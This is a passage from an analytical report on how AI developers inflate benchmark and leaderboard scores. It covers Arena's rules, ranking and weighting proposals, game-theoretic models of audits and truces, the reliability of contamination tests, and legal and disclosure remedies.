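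Arena has not adopted these proposals. Its current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allow developers to test multiple versions before release, "subject to our system's constraints", but set no maximum number. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena sends them the results privately. An earlier version of the rules from April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), had the same provisions.

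Arena has tightened other rules. In 2025 it promised provisional scores that would last until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. The current rules apply provisional scores to any model tested anonymously before release, however many models the developer tested, but no longer set a number of fresh votes. The developer still benefits from choosing the version that voters like best.

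The rules also address what Meta did with Llama 4. A developer can get an early score for a model that is available only on Arena, but it has to confirm in writing that this is the model it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. This makes it harder to enter a special version, but developers can still tune the real product to voters' tastes.

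#### Choosing a favourite in advance

A developer can also benefit from luck by releasing several near-identical models and advertising whichever ranks highest. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* simulates this with Arena's data from January 2026. Entering one extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more.

The paper proposes You-Rank-We-Rank, a system in which each developer has to rank its own models. No model can then have a higher score than one its developer placed above it. The two identical models that Singh and colleagues entered on Arena scored 1069 and 1052. Under the existing rules, a developer could always advertise 1069. Under the new system, it would have to rank one copy above the other before they were scored. If the copy it ranked higher got 1052, both would get 1052. Since it would pick wrongly half the time, its best score would average 1060.5, the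 same as if it had entered one copy.

This works without anyone having to detect which models are copies. But a developer may not know which of its models is better, or may have a reason to misreport it. For example, a developer with a closed model and a slightly weaker open one might rank the open one first to protect that model's chance of leading the open-weight leaderboard. The paper suggests applying the system separately to each leaderboard, or ignoring the developer's order once there are enough votes to show which model is better. The system assumes that developers release every model they enter, so it would not replace limits on private testing.

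### Weighting the tasks

Most benchmarks report a plain average, which makes every question equally valuable to a developer. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, calculate what the weights should be if the evaluator expects developers to respond to them. For a single task, the best weight is

xw / (x + rs)

where w is the value of better performance to society, x is how easily the developer can improve it, s is how much results vary by chance, and r is the developer's dislike of risk. Chance matters because a cautious developer won't pay for training that may not show up in its score.

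Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, with w = 1. The first has x = 4 and rs = 1, which gives it a weight of 0.8. The second has x = 1 and rs = 4, so its weight is 0.2. A plain average would count them equally and reward the developer too much for effort on the second task, where its results depend mostly on luck.

Haupt and colleagues used small open models to estimate these quantities for the questions in OLMES, a collection that includes MMLU and HellaSwag. Fine-tuning, or extra training on examples with answers, was the cheapest way to improve performance on half the questions. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, was cheapest for only 14%. Improving performance on a question in that 14% cost a median of 29 times as much as on one where fine-tuning was cheapest. A plain average would therefore encourage developers to focus on what they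 can fine-tune cheaply. HellaSwag's scores also varied about three times as much by chance as MMLU's, after adjusting for difficulty.

The value of a task is harder to estimate because it is partly a moral judgement. The researchers based their estimate on a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. By that standard, every mathematics question was worth less than at least one general knowledge question. Scientists might well disagree. The researchers say their measure leaves out consumers, students and safety.

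The formula also treats a higher score as a real improvement, so it doesn't distinguish useful training from memorised answers. If the score on a leaked question is easy to raise, a large x could even give that question more weight. Weighting can therefore direct honest effort to the right tasks, but evaluators would still need another defence against contamination. The main model has only one developer, though an extension with two competitors leads to a formula of the same form.

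### When a private test measures something else

These designs can also have side effects that would not show up in a model of one developer and one test. Dave and colleagues simulated a whole market to look for them. Six developers compete over 40 monthly rounds for 51 groups of customers, with 13 benchmarks, a regulator, investors and news media. In some runs the developers, regulator and investors follow simple rules, and in others a language model makes their decisions.

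Each developer's model has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. The researchers compared each benchmark's published score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most closely matched what it measured. When they replaced public tests with private ones, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on ten benchmarks. It widened on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning, and did so in all ten of the main runs with a language model.

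The gap widened because the simulated private tests don't weight the six abilities quite as the public ones do. Clinical Reasoning mainly tests knowledge, but its private version gives more credit for reasoning. The simulated developers are better at reasoning than at knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole reward reasoning more. Suppose a model scores 50 for knowledge and 70 for reasoning. A public test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35% would score it at 57. A private version that weights them equally would score it at 60. The model is no more useful to a hospital, so the gap grows by 3 points.

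The opposite happened on most benchmarks. Credit moved from an ability developers had worked hard on to ones they had neglected, so scores came closer to what customers experienced.

The researchers ran several checks on this explanation. When they made the tests private but kept the weights the same, no benchmark's gap widened consistently. For 12 of the 13 benchmarks, the change was in the same direction in the runs with simple rules as in those with a language model, so the result doesn't depend much on how the language model reasons.

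But the checks also show that, in the rule-based runs, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same models with different weights. Developers' responses to secrecy, which matter most for gaming, contributed very little. Their earlier investments did matter, since the researchers got the direction wrong on three benchmarks when they used the models' starting abilities instead of their final ones.

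The researchers also chose the abilities, the weights and the customers' needs. When they began the simulation with a different set of benchmarks, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. The researchers describe their results as hypotheses and did not test whether any real private benchmark shifts credit in this way. The count of ten out of thirteen therefore does not show how often private tests work in practice.

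Evaluators can act on this warning even if they don't trust the simulation. Before replacing a public test with a private one, they could give both to models that had no chance to prepare for either. If models strong at reasoning consistently do better on the private version, the two tests measure different things, and a change in the ranking may have nothing to do with gaming.

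## Can detection, penalties or agreements keep developers honest?

A well-designed test makes gaming less rewarding. Penalties can also deter developers, but only if they are likely to be caught, and current detection methods often miss contamination. Agreements among developers have a similar weakness, because a developer can break a promise about its training data without its rivals noticing.

### Why a bigger penalty may not reduce gaming

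Suppose a developer gains 2 units if it games a benchmark undetected and loses 8 if the evaluator catches it. Each audit subtracts 1 unit from the evaluator's payoff, and catching gaming adds 4. Assume for now that an audit always finds gaming. Economists call this an inspection game. Each cell gives the developer's payoff and then the evaluator's.

| | Evaluator audits | Evaluator doesn't audit |
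|---|---|---|
| **Developer games** | −8, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **Developer stays honest** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A developer that expects an audit stays honest, which makes the audit a waste of money. If the evaluator then stops auditing, the developer starts gaming the benchmark. Because no pair of fixed choices is stable, each side has to be unpredictable in equilibrium.

If the evaluator audits with probability a, gaming earns the developer an average of

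2(1 − a) − 8a = 2 − 10a

An honest developer earns 0, so the developer is indifferent between honesty and gaming when a is 20%. If the developer games with probability g, an audit earns the evaluator 4g − 1 on average, which is zero when g is 25%. The evaluator therefore audits 20% of launches, and the developer games the benchmark in 25% of all launches.

If the developer's loss rises from 8 to 18, gaming earns 2 − 20a, so audits fall to 10% of launches. Gaming stays at 25% because its rate depends only on the evaluator's costs and rewards. With fewer audits, the share of launches with undetected gaming rises from 20% to 22.5%. Cheaper audits would help more. If an audit cost 0.5 units instead of 1, gaming would fall to 12.5%.

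The result changes if the evaluator can commit to an audit rate in advance. If it must audit 21% of launches regardless of what it expects to find, the developer loses 0.1 units on average by gaming, so it stays honest. A bigger penalty then helps, because with a loss of 18 the evaluator needs to audit only about 11% of launches.

An evaluator's commitment to audit is hard to keep because, once developers are honest, every audit costs money and finds nothing. A law, a prepaid budget or a public random draw could stop the evaluator from skipping audits. Gujarat's reform similarly fixed in advance how many pollution readings engineers would repeat.

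If an undetected inflated score does 4 units of damage to an evaluator's ranking, the evaluator loses an average of 1 unit per launch without a commitment and about 0.2 with one. But some evaluators may not want to commit, because if they benefit from the publicity of catching a cheating developer, they have nothing to gain from honest ones.

### How reliable are contamination tests?

Real audits often fail to find gaming. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three contamination tests on 25 AI models. The tests gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%), counting inconclusive results as failures.

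The most successful test compares how well a model predicts the suspect text with how well it predicts similar text it has never seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases when the researchers had unseen text from the same sources, but real benchmarks rarely come with such text. When the researchers instead compared different parts of the same benchmark, the test flagged all three sizes of OLMo 2 as having trained on two sets of questions that, according to the researchers, were not in the training data. This may have happened because the parts differed in style or difficulty.

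In the 18 cases involving OLMo 2, the three tests were each right between 9 and 13 times, although one of them could not run in three cases. Always answering "not contaminated" would have been right 15 times. The study's answer key is also questionable, because it counts MMLU as unseen, while Godey and colleagues found matches for about 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's training data.

A simpler test gives a model the first part of a problem and checks whether it can complete it. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried this on seven models with problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, which none of the models could have seen. No model completed a problem exactly from its first 60%, but from the first 80%, they did so in 6.2% of cases. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess.

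Completing a problem word for word from a short opening is therefore good evidence that a model has seen it before, but failing to do so is only weak evidence that it hasn't. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 exactly from their first 60%. A DeepSeek model built on it completed only 2.6%. The additional training may have removed the word-for-word recall but left some of the benefit of exposure, though Anand doesn't claim to have proved this. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* also reports that detectors did little better than chance when contamination came from worked reasoning examples.

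#### How much contamination can an audit miss?

An audit may find nothing because the benchmark is clean or because the audit is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest leaked share of a benchmark that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting, if it allows a 5% risk of a false alarm:

2.486 / (e√m)

m is the number of questions, and e is the difference in the test's average reading between seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. With 500 questions and e = 0.5, the smallest share is about 22%.

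Suppose instead that a developer leaks 50 of the 500 questions. By the same approximation, the audit has only about a 30% chance of detecting the leak. If the model would have answered 60% of the leaked questions correctly anyway and now gets them all right, its score rises by 4 points, which could easily decide first place.

In the inspection game, weak audits also have to be more frequent to deter gaming. If an audit has a 30% chance of detecting gaming and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and anyone accused takes a loss of 8, the evaluator would have to audit about 77% of launches, up from 20%. False alarms raise the required rate because they punish honest developers too, so honesty offers less protection.

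These figures are rough. Shihab and colleagues tested the formula directly in nine trials where it recommended small samples, and it chose the wrong number of questions in all nine. Simulating the whole audit beforehand gave more dependable results. Their main advice still holds: an auditor who reports "no evidence of contamination" should also report how much contamination the audit could have detected.

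### Fresh questions and independent re-runs

An evaluator can give models new versions of old questions instead of looking for traces of memorization. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn each problem into a template, with one program to choose new values and another to compute the answer. All 16 models did worse on the new versions of AIME 2024 problems than on the originals, and their average accuracy fell from 84.46% to 70.25%. The drop was half as large on AIME 2025, which had been public for less time.

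The new versions might have been harder, so the researchers applied the same method to two other benchmarks. Scores rose by 0.35 points on GSM8K, a set of easy and widely known problems, and barely changed on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less well known. Experts also accepted all 220 of the competition-level items they checked. This is good evidence that familiarity had inflated the AIME scores, but it isn't conclusive, because some new versions broke a shortcut that worked on the original problem and so may have been harder.

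The drop also doesn't prove that any developer cheated. Some of the researchers work at ByteDance, whose Seed models were among those tested, but the method is cheap enough for others to repeat. Converting all 1,319 GSM8K problems cost about $100, and AIME problems cost about $11 each. The method works best where a program can compute the answer, which rules out much of what customers use AI for.

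Coding agents can face a similar check. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The comparison lacks a control like GSM8K, so some of the drop could be because the changed tasks are harder.

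The same work repeated an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker that looked for signs that a model knew rules found only in a task's hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't give the singers' vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. An AI judge found hidden rules of this kind in its lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A knowledgeable model could guess some rules, including usual vocal ranges, so the jump between the two models is stronger evidence than the 34 cases alone.

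Independent re-runs are most useful for catching special versions and favourable settings, as when LMArena tested the public version of Llama 4 Maverick, but they need careful records. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4's score on a test of office tasks rose from 49% to 57% when researchers corrected the benchmark. Anyone who compared scores from before and after without knowing about the correction would have mistaken it for an improvement in the model, or missed 8 points of inflation in the old score because the correction offset them.

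### Can repeated launches sustain honesty?

Developers can also punish one another. They launch new models repeatedly, so a developer that games a benchmark at one launch may face rivals who do the same at the next. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two honest developers earn 5 units each, a lone gamer earns 7, and two gamers earn 3 each. Suppose each developer stays honest until it notices the other gaming, and then games at every later launch. A developer that games first gains 2 units at that launch but loses 2 at every launch after its rival notices.

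Let δ be the value today of 1 unit at the next launch, and let p be the chance that a rival notices a breach. Honesty pays if

2pδ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2

More rivals make the truce harder to sustain. If four developers share the same market, each earns 2.5 when all are honest. If a developer that games the benchmark alone still earns 7, it gains 4.5 by breaking the truce. When all four game the benchmark, each earns 0.5, which is still 2 less per launch than under the truce. The table shows how likely rivals must be to notice a breach for the truce to hold.

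| Value today of 1 unit at the next launch | Two developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 100% | no chance is high enough |
| **0.8** | 25% | 56% |
| **0.9** | 11% | 25% |
| **0.95** | 5% | 12% |

Patient developers can therefore sustain a truce even if they miss most breaches. The same reasoning applies to the contamination game, where a developer that breaks its promise to abstain gains 0.11 at once but loses 0.29 at every later launch. If breaches were always visible, developers would keep the promise as long as they valued 1 unit at the next launch at 0.28 units or more today.

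False alarms are a bigger threat to a truce. If each of four honest developers has a 5% chance of looking guilty at each launch, there is a 19% chance that at least one does in each round of launches. A truce that ended at the first suspicion would last about five rounds on average. Developers could forgive a suspected breach after a few launches, but a milder punishment would deter less.

New companies also weaken a truce. A start-up that may run out of money before its next launch has little reason to care what happens at that launch. If it climbs the ranking by gaming benchmarks, the established developers lose business even though they all kept their word.

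#### What could developers agree on?

An agreement not to game benchmarks would be easier to keep if it covered things rivals can check, such as each test's harness, time limits and number of runs. If developers also published a score from a standard set-up, as SPEC requires of computer makers, a rival could repeat the test and challenge a score that didn't match.

Six large AI companies made a joint commitment in the White House accord of September 2026, but it doesn't address benchmark gaming. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary and lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Better internal controls might make staff more careful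 with test data, but they don't determine which scores a company publishes or how it obtains them.

### Does the law cover inflated scores?

American law already prohibits some false claims about AI performance. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the model behind the tool could effectively classify only academic writing, and Chris Mufarrige, one of the agency's directors, said the product "did no better than a coin toss".

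The FTC approved the final order that August by a 3-0 vote. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless the claims are not misleading and it has reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers, and file compliance reports. The FTC's list of terms includes no fine, so the case is a weak deterrent by itself, although a company that breaks a final order can face civil penalties.

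Mufarrige also argued that misleading claims about AI make it harder for "legitimate providers" to reach customers, according to the FTC. An honest developer suffers this harm when a rival inflates its scores. Competitors can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law, without waiting for the FTC.

Benchmark claims are harder to challenge than Workado's, because a published score may be accurate even if the model had memorised some of the answers. The FTC can still treat a literally true claim as deceptive if it leaves a false impression that matters to customers. The strongest case would involve a special version of a model, like Meta's experimental Maverick. A case about training on the test task would be much weaker, because the developer could say that the training improved the model.

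*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about training as well as testing. If so, the FTC could demand records that rivals and researchers can't see.

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 protects investors by prohibiting false or misleading statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies. A start-up that raised money using a score it knew was inflated could be liable. But the authorities would have to prove that it had acted knowingly or recklessly, and that investors would have considered the score important. Both would be hard to prove if test questions had accidentally entered the training data with ordinary web text.

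#### Do the new audits reach benchmark scores?

Under the White House accord, the six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors' task is to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They might examine a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, but would have little reason to check an advertised coding score.

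Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It too is a safety law, so it probably covers benchmark results only when a developer relies on them as evidence that a model is safe.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested the models and what the results were, and to publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it with standardised methods. The European Commission can fine a company that gives it misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

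These powers could help officials uncover an inflated score, but the detailed documents go to regulators rather than customers. The public summary describes training data too broadly to show whether it includes a few thousand test questions. The Act doesn't require developers to publish every benchmark result or use the same harness as their rivals.

### Publishing an audit trail

Reporting norms could fill some of this gap without a new law. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with the results of a manual review of the benchmark, any requirements missing from the task descriptions, the steps taken to limit leaks, and a separate score on the cleanest questions. The same rule would apply to companies' internal tests.

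OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but, as Ganhotra points out, did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't remove the faulty tasks and recalculate the rankings.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* shows how much a second score can matter. It compared four base models, which are models before their final stages of training, on 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base came first with an average of 85.2%, but fell to last with 68.6% when the researchers gave no credit for test items that a model could write out unprompted. As with ERNIE's HumanEval score, the adjustment may be too harsh, but it also misses any leak that a model doesn't recite.

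An audit trail should describe the leak check as well as its result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording what kind of material the auditor looked for, how much access they had, how often the detector raises false alarms, and how long the benchmark had been public when the model's training ended. Even a thorough check covers only one model, because the questions may leak into the next model's training data.

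A developer could falsify its audit trail, but a court or regulator could act more easily on a specific false statement, such as a claim to have removed all test questions, than on a score published without explanation. Disclosure would therefore make the existing laws more useful. It would also help rivals detect breaches of a truce, which they must be able to do for the truce to last.

### Buyers who run their own tests

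Customers with enough money at stake can rely less on published scores, but many now rely on them. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

A buyer can expose serious inflation with a small test of its own. Suppose one model would complete 70% of a company's tasks and another 60%, even though the second scores higher on a public benchmark. If the company tries each model on 50 tasks and the results are independent, the better model will score higher about 85% of the time. With 200 tasks, that rises to about 98%.

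Small differences are harder to detect. If the true rates were 70% and 67%, the worse model would score higher in about a quarter of 200-task trials. The company would lose less by choosing wrongly, but developers would still have a reason to inflate their scores by a few points to attract customers who don't run trials.

Many small customers can't afford good trials, and those that run their own repeat work others have already done. They could save money by pooling their results while keeping the tasks secret, so that developers couldn't train on them.
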